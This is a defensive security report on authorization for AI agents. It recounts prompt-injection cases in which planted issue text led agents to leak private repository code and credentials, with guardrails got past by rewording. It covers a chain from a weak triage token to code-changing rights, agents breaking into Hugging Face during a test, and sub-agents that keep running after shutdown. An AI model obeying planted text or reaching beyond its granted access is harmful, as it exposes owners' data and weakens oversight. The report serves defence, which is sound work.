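Agents launched by other agents are also harder to stop. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unnoticed. A company that disables a misbehaving agent therefore also has to find any sub-agents it launched and revoke their credentials.

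## How access spreads from an agent to other systems

An attacker who controls one agent can get further without a second one, because the agent already connects to databases, code repositories and cloud services. Security engineers call this kind of spread *lateral movement*, which means using access to one system or agent to gain access to another. It can take three routes:

- The agent's token already covers several systems.
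- The agent's environment (the machine it runs on, with its files and settings) holds further secrets that the agent can read.
- A system behind the agent accepts whatever arrives from the agent's account, whoever sent it.

Suppose an attacker has planted text in the source code that the release agent reads. If one token covers both the website and the build archive, the agent can damage either. If a backup program on the same machine left a key to the customer database there, the agent can read that key. And if the attacker copies the agent's token, the website will accept changes from the attacker's laptop. In each case the target system receives a valid credential and a request that the credential allows, so the request passes its permission check.

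### A token that covers several systems

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, a team describes an automated job in plain English and an AI agent carries it out. Sasi Levi's *GitLost*, published on 6 July, describes how researchers at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, got such an agent to publish the contents of a private repository. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue, post a comment in reply, and read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

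The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a vice president of sales. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched one file from the public repository and one from a private one, and posted the contents of both in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

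GitHub received two ordinary requests, one to read a file in a private repository and one to post a comment. The workflow had permission to do both. Nothing in either request showed that a stranger's text had prompted it. That text came from someone unauthorized, who could be anyone able to open an issue.

The permissions allowed more data flows than the job needed. A job that answers public issues needs one flow, from the public repository to a public comment. In an organization with 200 private repositories, a token that can read all of them adds 200 flows, each from private code to a public page. Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, explains in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that teams allow this because granting broad access once is less work than deciding what each task needs.

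Levi calls the problem a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the configuration. Both views have some merit, because whoever set up the workflow gave access to private code to an agent that reads text from strangers, and GitHub's guardrails then failed to stop the leak. The published test runs come from Noma's own GitHub organization, so they show what these settings permit but are not evidence that a company lost data.

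Noma suggested that GitHub add a note to its documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, GitHub had not added the note when the article was published and did not respond to questions from The Register. Kiteworks later wrote that GitHub had updated its documentation, but it gave no details, and the claim lacks independent confirmation.

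The Next Web also reports Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw. That is probably true of the model's tendency to follow planted text. But the leak was preventable, because an agent whose token covered only the public repository could not have read the private file. Some teams want an agent to compare public bug reports with private code. They cannot remove its permission to read that code, so they would have to control the comments it posts, for example by having a person approve them.

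### Secrets in the agent's environment

Keeping a token from an agent achieves little if a copy remains on the same machine. Google's developers ran into this problem with gemini-cli, a coding agent that Google develops in a public GitHub repository. Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, describes how an outsider could have gone from opening an issue there to changing the product's code. He published it in May, before he reported the ADK flaw. The permissions formed a chain:

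1. Anyone could open an issue. A triage agent read each new one and ran its tools without waiting for approval.
2. The triage job's token could edit issues and start other jobs, but it could not change the code. The developers had deliberately left the token out of the agent's settings because the agent read text from strangers. But an earlier step in the job had saved a copy to disk, where the agent could read it.
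3. The token could start a routine test job, which had a stronger token that could change the code. Whoever started the test could also choose which version of the code it ran.
4. An outsider could therefore have used the weak token to obtain the strong one, and then altered the code that Google ships to users.

GitHub would have had no reason to refuse any of these requests. The request to start the test would have come with a token that allowed starting jobs, and the change to the code with a token that allowed changing code. A reviewer who looked only at the triage token's permissions would have missed the danger as well, since changing code was not among them. By the formula for agents that can trigger one another, the triage job's effective authority was

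E(triage) = P(triage) ∪ P(test)

where P again stands for a set of permissions. The test job is ordinary automation, so a company that maps only its agents would leave it out.

Pillar ran the full chain on copies of the two workflows in its own GitHub organization. Its only change was to relax the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) so that planted text was more likely to work. Lisichkin considers this fair because the demonstration concerned what an attacker could do after a successful injection. He also argues that a system prompt is not a reliable security boundary, so getting past it would not change the underlying vulnerability.

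That reasoning holds for the permissions, which were the same whatever the prompt said, but it doesn't show how often Google's actual prompt would have stopped an attacker. Pillar has some evidence on this from google/draco, another Google repository with the same kind of triage workflow, where planted text made the live agent publish an API key and other credentials. Pillar removed them from the page and told Google, which contained the problem in less than a day. Lisichkin says the model had refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, so its refusals evidently depended on how an attacker phrased the request.

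At least eight other Google repositories used the same workflow. Pillar traced its spread to example files and a best-practices page that Google had published, so other organizations may have copied it too.

Google released a fix on 24 April, eight days after Pillar's first report. The software now enforces a team's detailed list of permitted tools when automatic approval is on. Previously, it ignored the list in that mode. Lisichkin warns that an agent can still find a token on disk if the list includes any tool that reads files.

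In June, after seeing injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' agents, Microsoft (2026) advised defenders to treat a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has access to secrets, file-reading tools, or an external communication channel.

### Systems that accept anything from the agent's account

Someone who steals an agent's token can use it without going through the agent. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to take data from the companies' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce stores customer and sales records. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account on another without knowing the password. The connecting service gets an access token, and often a refresh token that it can exchange for new access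 tokens.

Salesloft, the company behind Drift, confirmed that intruders were in its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. Google's threat-intelligence researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), found that the attackers used the tokens against Salesforce customers from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

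The attackers exported records of users, customer accounts, support cases and sales opportunities. CyberInsider reports that they then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. A support case may contain a password that a customer sent while asking for help, so a Salesforce token could lead to systems that were not connected to Drift.

The requests to Salesforce used tokens it had issued for Drift and were for records Drift had permission to read. Google said the theft involved no vulnerability in Salesforce, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The gate in Google's ADK repository had a similar weakness, since it accepted any comment from a trusted account. The Drift attackers also deleted their query jobs to make detection less likely, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025).

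On 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens, but did not say that thieves had stolen them. Google warned of the theft on 26 August. According to Wiz, the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then advised customers to treat the tokens for all Drift connections as compromised.

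### Token theft and the confused deputy

The Drift case was token theft, not a confused deputy, because Drift's agent did nothing for the thieves. They sent their requests to Salesforce themselves, and nobody had to mislead a model. The distinction matters because the two problems need different defences:

| | Confused deputy | Token theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the request | The agent | The thief |
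| What the attacker needs | A way to influence the agent | A copy of the token |
| A model that resists planted text | Helps | Makes no difference once the thief has the token |
| Limits built into the agent's tools | Apply to the request | Do not apply |
| A token that works only for its rightful holder | Does not help, because the agent is that holder | Helps |

Some attacks combine the two. In the gemini-cli chain, planted text would make the agent, acting as a confused deputy, hand over a token that the attacker would then use directly.

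Broad, standing permissions make both problems worse. Drift's customers had given it access to whole categories of records, although a chat with one website visitor would rarely need more than that visitor's record. The access also continued when nobody was chatting. If the thieves took the tokens by the end of June, as Salesloft's account suggests, they could still use the connections more than five weeks later.

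An attacker who manipulated the chat agent could in principle have misused the same permissions, but only at one company at a time. Salesloft held tokens for many customers, so a single theft exposed hundreds of customers.

Credentials also played a large part when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI reports that the agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. The agents also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, then used a service-account token to read the secret of a connector that manages access to clusters (groups of servers). According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the connector was shared, and a setup error had given it administrator rights in several clusters. An agent also tried to gain wider access with a temporary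 credential for a single server, but Hugging Face's systems refused. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials.

### What limits the spread

Most of the remedies predate AI agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts, and argues that the fix is the same whether or not AI is involved.

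Short-lived tokens give a thief less time. If the Drift tokens had expired after an hour and could not be renewed, tokens stolen in June would have been useless in August. But the thieves also had refresh tokens, so shortening the life of the access tokens alone would not have been enough. Expiry also does little against a fast attacker. The gemini-cli triage token stopped working when its job ended, but Pillar needed only a few minutes to exchange it for a stronger one.

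Using a separate token for each system limits what a thief gains by stealing one. It does not help much if the agent holds all the tokens at once, because a manipulated agent can still read with one and write with another. Noma's leak would have worked just as well with a separate token for each repository, as long as the workflow received them all. Each job therefore needs to start with only the tokens for its own task.

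GitHub has made narrow access easier to set up, though teams still have to choose the narrower settings. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs*, describes changes of 13 October that add narrower permissions for GitHub Apps (a type of account for automated tools) and simplify the move to expiring tokens.

Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach addresses the gemini-cli problem more directly. Lisichkin says secrets should be "architecturally unreachable, not just absent from the agent's env". GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes such a design for Agentic Workflows. The agent runs with restricted internet access in a container, which is an isolated part of the machine. It reaches its tools through a gateway in a separate container, so it can use a tool without holding the tool's key.

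The gateway protects the key from theft, but the agent can still ask a tool to do anything the key allows. MCP Directory's *GitLost*, published on an unofficial site about agent tools, traces Noma's leak to an MCP server that worked this way. The agent did not need to steal a credential because the server could fetch the private file on request.

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on free and paid plans on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). By default, the agent can only read, and separate jobs with their own permissions do the writing. This helps prevent a manipulated agent from changing code, but a permitted comment can still contain a private file. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the protections do not cover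 workflows to which a team grants write permission directly, or custom jobs. A custom job with a strong token, like the test job in gemini-cli, therefore still needs its own limits on who can start it and what code it runs.

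## Separate identities and tokens that narrow with each handover

A token that suits one agent's job can allow too much once that agent hands part of a task to another. For a single agent, the safe rule was to allow an action only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it. For a chain of n agents, the rule becomes

allowed = P_user ∩ P_task ∩ P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ … ∩ P_n

P_task is what the user granted for this task, and P_1 to P_n are the permissions the company approved for each agent in the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar limit, in which a deputy's effective authority is the intersection of its whole chain of delegation.

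A shared service account has the opposite effect because it holds the union P_1 ∪ P_2 ∪ … ∪ P_n, which can grow but never shrink as agents are added. In the chain, each added agent either shrinks the intersection or leaves it unchanged.

For an agent in the middle of a chain, P_i has to include what the agent may pass on as well as what it may do itself. Otherwise the rule would block useful work. For example, a company may build a finance agent because it doesn't want the agent that reads email to make payments. If P_1 contains only what the email agent may do itself, no request that passes through it can lead to a payment. If P_1 also includes what the email agent may pass on, the agent could forward a payment the user had asked for without being able to make payments itself.

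### How permission to read an invoice becomes a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a task can gain authority on the way:

1. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task and hands out the parts, to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message in which a stranger has planted text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this on to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction to reading.
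5. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays.

The boundary fails at step 4 because the payment service can identify the finance agent but can't determine that the user authorized only reading. Checking the user's permissions would not necessarily help, since she may well be allowed to pay invoices even though she didn't request a payment.

Now suppose every handover requires a new, narrower token. This narrowing is called *attenuation*. The user is Maya, and each token has five fields. One field, the *audience*, names the system that may accept the token.

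| Token | User | Acting agent | Audience | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya to orchestrator | Maya | Orchestrator | Mail server | Read the invoice folder | 10:30 |
| Orchestrator to finance agent | Maya | Finance agent, for the orchestrator | Mail server | Read message 118 | 10:05 |
| Needed for the payment | Maya | Finance agent, for the orchestrator | Payment service | Pay invoice 118 | Never issued |

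The planted text can still mislead both models, and the finance agent may still try to pay. If the agent presents its existing token to the payment service, the service rejects it because the token is for a different audience and allows only reading. If the agent requests a payment token, the token issuer refuses because Maya's grant did not include payments. These checks work even if nobody recognises the planted text as malicious. *Authorization Architectures* makes the same point about a calendar invitation that asks an assistant to email out salary data.

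The replay works only if the finance agent has no other way to pay. If it also keeps a credential for a nightly payment run, it can pay the invoice with that credential, and the narrow token makes no difference. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes this problem formally. If C_0 is the authority behind the original request, an agent breaks the rule when it uses a privilege outside C_0 that it has from another source. Ordinary tokens don't prevent this because, as Gallo explains, holding one is enough to use it, whatever request prompted the use. The payment service must therefore require a token derived from a grant for this particular payment, and the nightly run must use a separate process whose credentials the finance agent can't reach during Maya's task.

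The "user" and "acting agent" fields also help investigators if each agent has its own identity. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited in *Authorization Architectures*, only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

### What the building blocks do

Several existing technologies can supply parts of these tokens. Most are RFCs, numbered specifications published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

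| Building block | What it does | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | Swaps a token for a new one that records who is acting for whom | Does not tie the token to its holder, and narrows the scope only if the issuer's rules require it |
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707) | Restrict a token to one server | Do not limit what the agent does on that server |
| Mutual TLS (RFC 8705) and DPoP (RFC 9449) | Make a token work only for a program that holds the matching key | Do not show whether the agent is using the token for the right purpose |
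| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a cryptographic identity and renews its keys automatically | Does not identify the user or the task |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Let a holder narrow a token but never widen it | Work only if the receiving server understands the restrictions |

Tying tokens to their holders would probably have helped in the Drift theft, but not in the invoice case.

SPIFFE addresses the problem that an agent needs a credential before it can ask for one. *Authorization Architectures* recommends separating the credential that proves only which program is running from the one that grants authority to act. The second is issued after the system has checked the user, the company's policy and the proposed call. The survey also recommends approving an agent again when it gains a tool, because an agent approved for reading calendars poses a different risk once it can send payments.

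Macaroons are tokens whose restrictions, called caveats, nobody can remove. They rely on a message authentication code (MAC), a function that computes a short signature from a key and a text and that nobody can practically run backwards. With k as the issuer's secret key, *id* as the token's identifier and c_i as the i-th caveat, the signatures are

s_0 = MAC(k, id)  and  s_i = MAC(s_{i−1}, c_i)

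The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. The orchestrator can use that signature as the key to add the caveat "message 118 only" without contacting the issuer. The finance agent can't remove that caveat, because it would need the earlier signature, which it can't recover. The mail server has k, so it can recompute the sequence of signatures and compare the last one with the token's. Biscuit tokens can also only be narrowed, but they express their restrictions as rules in a logic language.

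The orchestrator still has its original, wider token, so a caveat protects Maya from the finance agent but not from the orchestrator. Token exchange has a different weakness, because every handover requires a call to a central service. But that service can log or refuse each handover, whereas an agent can narrow a macaroon and pass it on without notifying anyone else.

None of these formats translates a request into a scope. An ordinary OAuth scope such as "email.send" does not specify a recipient. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) can add details such as an amount, but somebody still has to choose them. In another example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The grant allows up to $1,500, and the booking agent proposes to charge $847. A payment service can enforce the $1,500 limit, but it can't check whether $847 is the cheapest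 fare.

If the model chooses the scope, planted text can influence the choice. The company could ask the user to approve each scope, but that takes effort, and users may not read each one carefully. It could also prepare fixed scopes for common tasks. These are easier to check, but they won't fit unusual requests. For repetitive work such as summarising invoices, fixed scopes seem better.

### Where the standards stand

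The Model Context Protocol covers one connection, from a client to a server. Its authorization specification of 28 July 2026 requires resource indicators, so a token issued for one server should not work on another. The client can also start with a narrow scope and request a wider one when the server reports that the scope is insufficient. A manipulated agent can make the same request, so the protection from starting narrow depends on who decides whether to grant it.

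The specification does not narrow a token at each handover between agents or carry the user's task along the chain. It also builds on OAuth 2.1, which was still an IETF draft when *Authorization Architectures* reviewed the field in August. The working group planned to submit the draft for approval in December.

Many MCP servers lack even basic authentication. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a measurement study of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

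IETF participants have proposed a broader design in a draft called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (AIMS). It treats an agent as a running program with delegated authority and requires that information about the user and the system survive each handover. The July version was an individual submission that no IETF working group had adopted. According to *Authorization Architectures*, the draft implies that something should check each call, but does not specify how to do this or how to cancel authority when a task ends. A separate IETF group, WIMSE, is drafting ways for programs to carry their identity and authorization across systems.

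NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that identifies authentication, governance and reliable attribution of actions as gaps, and calls for logs that agents can't alter. The paper describes a problem to work on and doesn't yet set requirements for companies.

Commercial platforms have not solved this problem either. On Amazon Bedrock Agents, an agent can call another named agent, but it uses the permissions granted to its role rather than a narrowed copy of those the user delegated. *Authorization Architectures* compared Bedrock with a standard MCP set-up and a hypothetical workflow between two organizations, and found that none of the three narrowed authority at each handover.

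### Testing a broker

*Delegation Without Trust* combines the building blocks in a single program and attacks it. Panduranga Sai Varma Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi, who wrote the paper, work at VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model produces, and ask whether the agent can still exceed its delegated authority. This is a sensible test because it doesn't depend on how well any particular model resists planted text.

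The paper derives eight requirements from four threats: confused deputies, stolen tokens, escalation through planted text, and compromised sub-agents. The table shows which standards directly meet each requirement, in the authors' judgement, and how much of it MCP provides by default.

| Requirement | Standards that meet it directly | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |
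| Narrow the scope at every handover | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
| Tie tokens to their holders | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly |
| Keep tokens short-lived | OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE and others | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE | Partly |
| Revoke authority promptly along the chain | None | Partly |
| Keep a complete log that reveals tampering | None | No |
| Make decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |

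The MCP entries for key replacement, revocation and logging are doubtful, because another table in the same paper rates all three differently.

The paper also examines three toolkits for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. It tests LangGraph by running it with a scripted step in place of the model, but only inspects the relevant code of the other two. By default, none met any of the eight requirements. None is presented as an authorization system, so the result is a warning to developers who assume that someone else has handled the problem.

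The proposed solution is a *broker*, a program between the agents and their tools. At each handover, it issues a narrower, short-lived token that works only for the receiving agent. Before each tool call, it checks the token's signature, holder and restrictions, and whether anyone has revoked it. The test version has about 160 lines of Python.

The broker was compared with a "default runtime" that passes one broad token to every agent and lets the model decide what to do. All four attacks succeeded against the default runtime and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove a restriction and to use a token that descended from a revoked one. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all of them under the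 default runtime, but an average of 1.5 under the broker. Each broker decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, far less time than a model needs to respond.

The gap between 8,100 and 1.5 mostly reflects the set-up. In the default runtime, the sub-agent could reach everything because the experimenters had given it a token for everything. Under the broker, it could reach exactly its sub-task, so 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks in the test. The paper puts more weight on the finding that a sub-agent's reach under the broker does not grow as the company adds systems. That is a real advantage, but it follows from the definition of a narrowed token, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

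The forgery test is also weaker evidence than its 200,000 attempts make it seem. A random guess at even a 128-bit signature has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, so the expected number of successes is about 6 × 10⁻³⁴. Such a test can reveal a programming error, but it provides little evidence of how strong the design is.

In the paper's sense of the term, a confused deputy misuses authority it already has. A broker that checks authority can't stop this if the token allows the action, so the claim to have blocked the confused deputy presumably refers to an attack that asked for something outside the agent's narrowed scope.

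A stolen token also worked when the attacker could present the victim's identity to the broker. The paper states this as an assumption of the design. It does not test the broker with a live model or inside any of the toolkits, and the code has not been released, so others can't repeat the experiment. None of the measurements of the broker come from LLM Shield. A comparison with agents that each have a carefully limited service account would have been more informative, since a company that already uses such accounts would want to know what narrowing the tokens adds.

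### Hardy's case for capabilities

Macaroons and Biscuit descend from the solution that Hardy proposed in 1988. In a capability system, Tymshare's compiler would have held one capability for (SYSX)STAT, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to supply, even if they knew the file's name. Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage, but his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent access-list systems because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms.

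Critics objected that programs could pass capabilities around without control and that nobody could take them back. On the first objection, Miller and colleagues point out that, in the systems they defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach. If two groups of programs are kept disconnected, neither can pass capabilities to the other.

That answer is weaker for AI agents, because an agent's token is often a string that the agent can paste into a public comment. The google/draco agent published credentials in much this way. Miller and colleagues are discussing references that the system controls and that a program can't turn into text. Tying a token to its holder restores some of this protection, because a stranger who copies the string can't use it.

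A deeper objection comes from Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused-deputy attacks. For every resource r that an attacker wants to change, at least one of these must hold:

- The final contents of r are the same whatever the attacker does.
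- The attacker could have written those contents to r directly.

Hardy's compiler fails both conditions, because the user determined what was written to the billing file and could not have written it himself. Capabilities prevent that attack, because the attacker has to supply the reference to the file. But Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities don't prevent attacks when the deputy already has the reference. In a *value attack*, the deputy copies something from a place the attacker can write to into a place he can't. In an attack through *implicit influence*, the attacker controls a condition that determines which of several privileged writes the deputy makes.

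They do prove that capabilities stop every such attack in their small programming language if the trusted code never obtains a capability for anything the attacker wants to change. But a deputy usually needs such access to do its job, and they concede that this condition makes the language "useless for almost all practical purposes".

#### An agent with several capabilities

Suppose an agent has two capabilities, one to read Maya's inbox and one to pay invoices. It needs both because she sometimes asks for summaries and sometimes for payments. If text planted by a stranger leads the agent to make a payment during a summary, that is implicit influence, because the stranger's text determines which capability the agent uses. He doesn't need to supply a capability or name an account the agent couldn't reach.

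The programmers of Hardy's compiler would have decided in advance which capability to use for each kind of output, but an agent's model chooses during the task, based on all the text it has read. Miller and colleagues argue that preventing confused deputies requires programs to select which authority they are using, according to a summary of their paper. That helps when the program selects correctly, but not when an attacker influences the selection.

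Strict capability rules prevent an agent from using authority it doesn't have. Quarkslab's medical assistant, for example, would have been safe if its tool had received a capability for the logged-in patient's record instead of accepting any patient number. But an agent that has two valuable capabilities at once can still use the wrong one, so *Authorization Architectures* goes too far when it claims that confused deputies cannot arise under these rules.

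Starting each job with only the capabilities it needs would solve the problem for Maya's summary, because that agent could only read. It won't protect her when she asks an agent to pay the invoices in her inbox, because that agent must be able to both read the inbox and make payments. A forged invoice can then supply the amount and the account number, which Rajani and colleagues would call a value attack.

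Their alternative is *provenance tracking*, which labels each value with who influenced it and blocks a write if any of them lacks the necessary permission. The full version also tracks who influenced the program's choices. They prove that it prevents every confused-deputy attack in their formal language, although *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) cautions that the guarantee has been proved only for that language.

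Full tracking would block too much if applied strictly to an AI agent. Everything a model produces may depend on everything it has read, so after one message from a stranger, the system would have to refuse all sensitive writes, including payments Maya wanted. Rajani and colleagues let programmers mark certain steps as exceptions. For instance, a compiler's user may legitimately affect his own bill by submitting a longer program. An invoice system needs a similar exception, such as a step that releases a payment only if the amount and account match an existing purchase order.

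### Revoking authority during a task

The other criticism of capabilities was that nobody could revoke them. Miller and colleagues solve this with a forwarder. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a database. She gives him a capability for a forwarder that relays his requests, and keeps the ability to turn it off. When she does, Bob still has his capability but can no longer use it to reach the database. Anyone he shared it with loses access at the same moment.

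A broker can do the same for agents, provided that every call passes through it. Revocation is slower if servers check tokens on their own. A server that looks only at the signature and the expiry time has no way to learn that somebody has revoked the token. The longest an agent can continue is

delay = min(time until the token expires, time until the server learns of the revocation)

If a token is revoked with five minutes left and the server receives no revocation notices, an agent that makes a call every two seconds can make 150 more calls. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this number but interrupt long tasks more often. People who have to reauthorize an agent repeatedly may grant it lasting approval to stop the requests.

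Tokens also expire at a fixed time, whatever happens in the task. If Maya cancels the summary at 10:02, the finance agent's token remains valid until 10:05, even though the agent no longer needs it. *Authorization Architectures* found no standard way to cancel authority when a task changes. A complete solution would also have to handle queued calls and data that sub-agents have stored.

Sub-agents that keep running after their supervisor stops are a harder case. Two rules would limit them:

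- A sub-agent's token never expires later than its supervisor's.
- A sub-agent can renew its token only while its supervisor is still active and authorized.

Revoking the supervisor's token must also revoke every token that descends from it, as it does in the VotalAI broker. A company can then stop a whole group of agents without finding each one first. But this fails if a sub-agent has its own service account, since that account doesn't descend from the supervisor's token. The finance agent's credential for nightly payments creates the same loophole.

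Revocation is weaker still when the sub-agent belongs to another organization. Reid and colleagues observe that organizations lose the power to act alone once their agents work in a shared environment. Maya's company can revoke its own grant, but it can't shut down a supplier's agents or force the supplier's servers to check for the revocation. It can limit outsiders to short-lived tokens and route their calls through a gateway it controls. Even then, revocation stops only future calls and can't undo a payment the finance agent has already made.

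## Checking each tool call outside the model

A narrow token limits what an agent can do but rarely specifies every detail of an action. Suppose a shop's support agent has a token for refunds of up to $500. The shop owes a customer $400, and text planted in a ticket leads the agent to send the money to a stranger's account instead. The account number is wrong, but the refund is within the token's scope, so the payment service accepts it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, notes that legitimate tools can become unsafe when their argument values come from untrusted sources.

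*Per-call authorization* checks, outside the model, whether a tool call is allowed with its actual argument values. *Capability gating*, which has little to do with Hardy's capabilities despite the name, determines only which tools an agent has. It can control whether a support agent has a refund tool, but per-call authorization is needed to decide whether the agent may refund $400 to this account. Checking the format of the account number doesn't help, because a stranger's account number has the same format as the customer's.

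In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a system should check that every access to every object is authorized, a principle they called *complete mediation*. They were wary even of reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed in the meantime. A company that approves a refund tool once and then executes every refund the model proposes falls far short of this principle. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended *fail-safe defaults*, which means refusing access unless there is a reason to allow it.

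### What three toolkits check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited the public code of three toolkits that developers use to connect models to tools, examining what happens between the model's tool call and its execution.

| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | The tool exists and, usually, the arguments have the right form | Whether the values are allowed |
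| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether the values are allowed |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list, and the Stripe key permits it | Whether the amount, customer and other details are right for this payment |

All three have capability gating, but none checks by default whether the model's argument values are authorized. Developers can add that check or require a person to approve the call. LangChain also lets them attach code that observes each call, but that code can't reliably block it. When a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not treat it as a security event.

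Mellafe Zuvic describes the gaps as design choices that leave authorization to the developer, and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the toolkits. This is a reasonable choice for a general toolkit, whose makers can't know which accounts a particular shop pays, but it is dangerous if the developer assumes the toolkit does the checking. The audit covers only particular versions of public code, so Stripe's remote MCP server may have further checks.

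To demonstrate the gap, he connected two LangChain tools to a mock payment system and supplied a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. He wrote the call himself instead of tricking a model into producing it, so the demonstration shows only what happens after an attack on the model has succeeded.

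### One payout in five stages

Mellafe Zuvic proposes a control called ScopeGate, which sits between the model and the tools and decides by fixed rules, without a language model. Suppose a shop's policy allows payouts of up to $500 to the merchant's verified account. It also requires an *idempotency key*, a reference that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. If the agent proposes a payout of $400 to the merchant, ScopeGate handles it like this:

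1. **Scope.** The policy lists the payout tool, so the call continues.
2. **Authorization.** The account is on the verified list.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount is an ordinary number between 0 and 500.
4. **Idempotency.** The surrounding software has supplied a key.
5. **Default deny.** The call has passed every stage, so the tool runs. A failure or an error at any stage would have led to a refusal.

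If planted text changes the account number, the call fails at stage 2 and the tool never runs. ScopeGate blocked the call from the LangChain demonstration at this stage. It would also have blocked the call if somebody had tampered with the model, because the decision doesn't depend on why the model made the call.

An early version had a bug at stage 3. It used a simple comparison to catch amounts above the ceiling, which failed for "not a number" (NaN), a special value that software uses for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. The two ways of writing the test therefore give different results:

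- Refuse if amount > 500. For NaN this is false, so the payment goes through.
- Allow only if 0 ≤ amount ≤ 500. For NaN this is also false, so the payment is refused.

The corrected version uses the second test. This illustrates why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to look for reasons to allow access instead of reasons to refuse it.

### How well ScopeGate did in tests

Tests with 48 fixed attacks exposed the bug, and none of them got through after the repair. The attacks included altered tool names, look-alike characters in account numbers, wrong data types and unusual amounts. In a further test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized calls failed. Another nine calls were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate and went through.

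These zeros mainly show that the tests found no further programming mistakes. If an account is not on the list, ScopeGate will refuse it however often the attacker tries. The tests are weaker evidence of how often it would block legitimate work. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but even a policy that wrongly refused one call in five would allow all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The same person built the control, wrote the attacks and ran the tests, but the code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

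Mellafe Zuvic also measured how often models attempt unauthorized calls when planted text presents the action as part of the user's task. The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. These rates count attempts only, since the test environment blocked the calls and no money moved. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini attempted the unauthorized call every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and both groups had models with high rates. The study gives no confidence interval for the comparison and does not establish which models companies use for such work.

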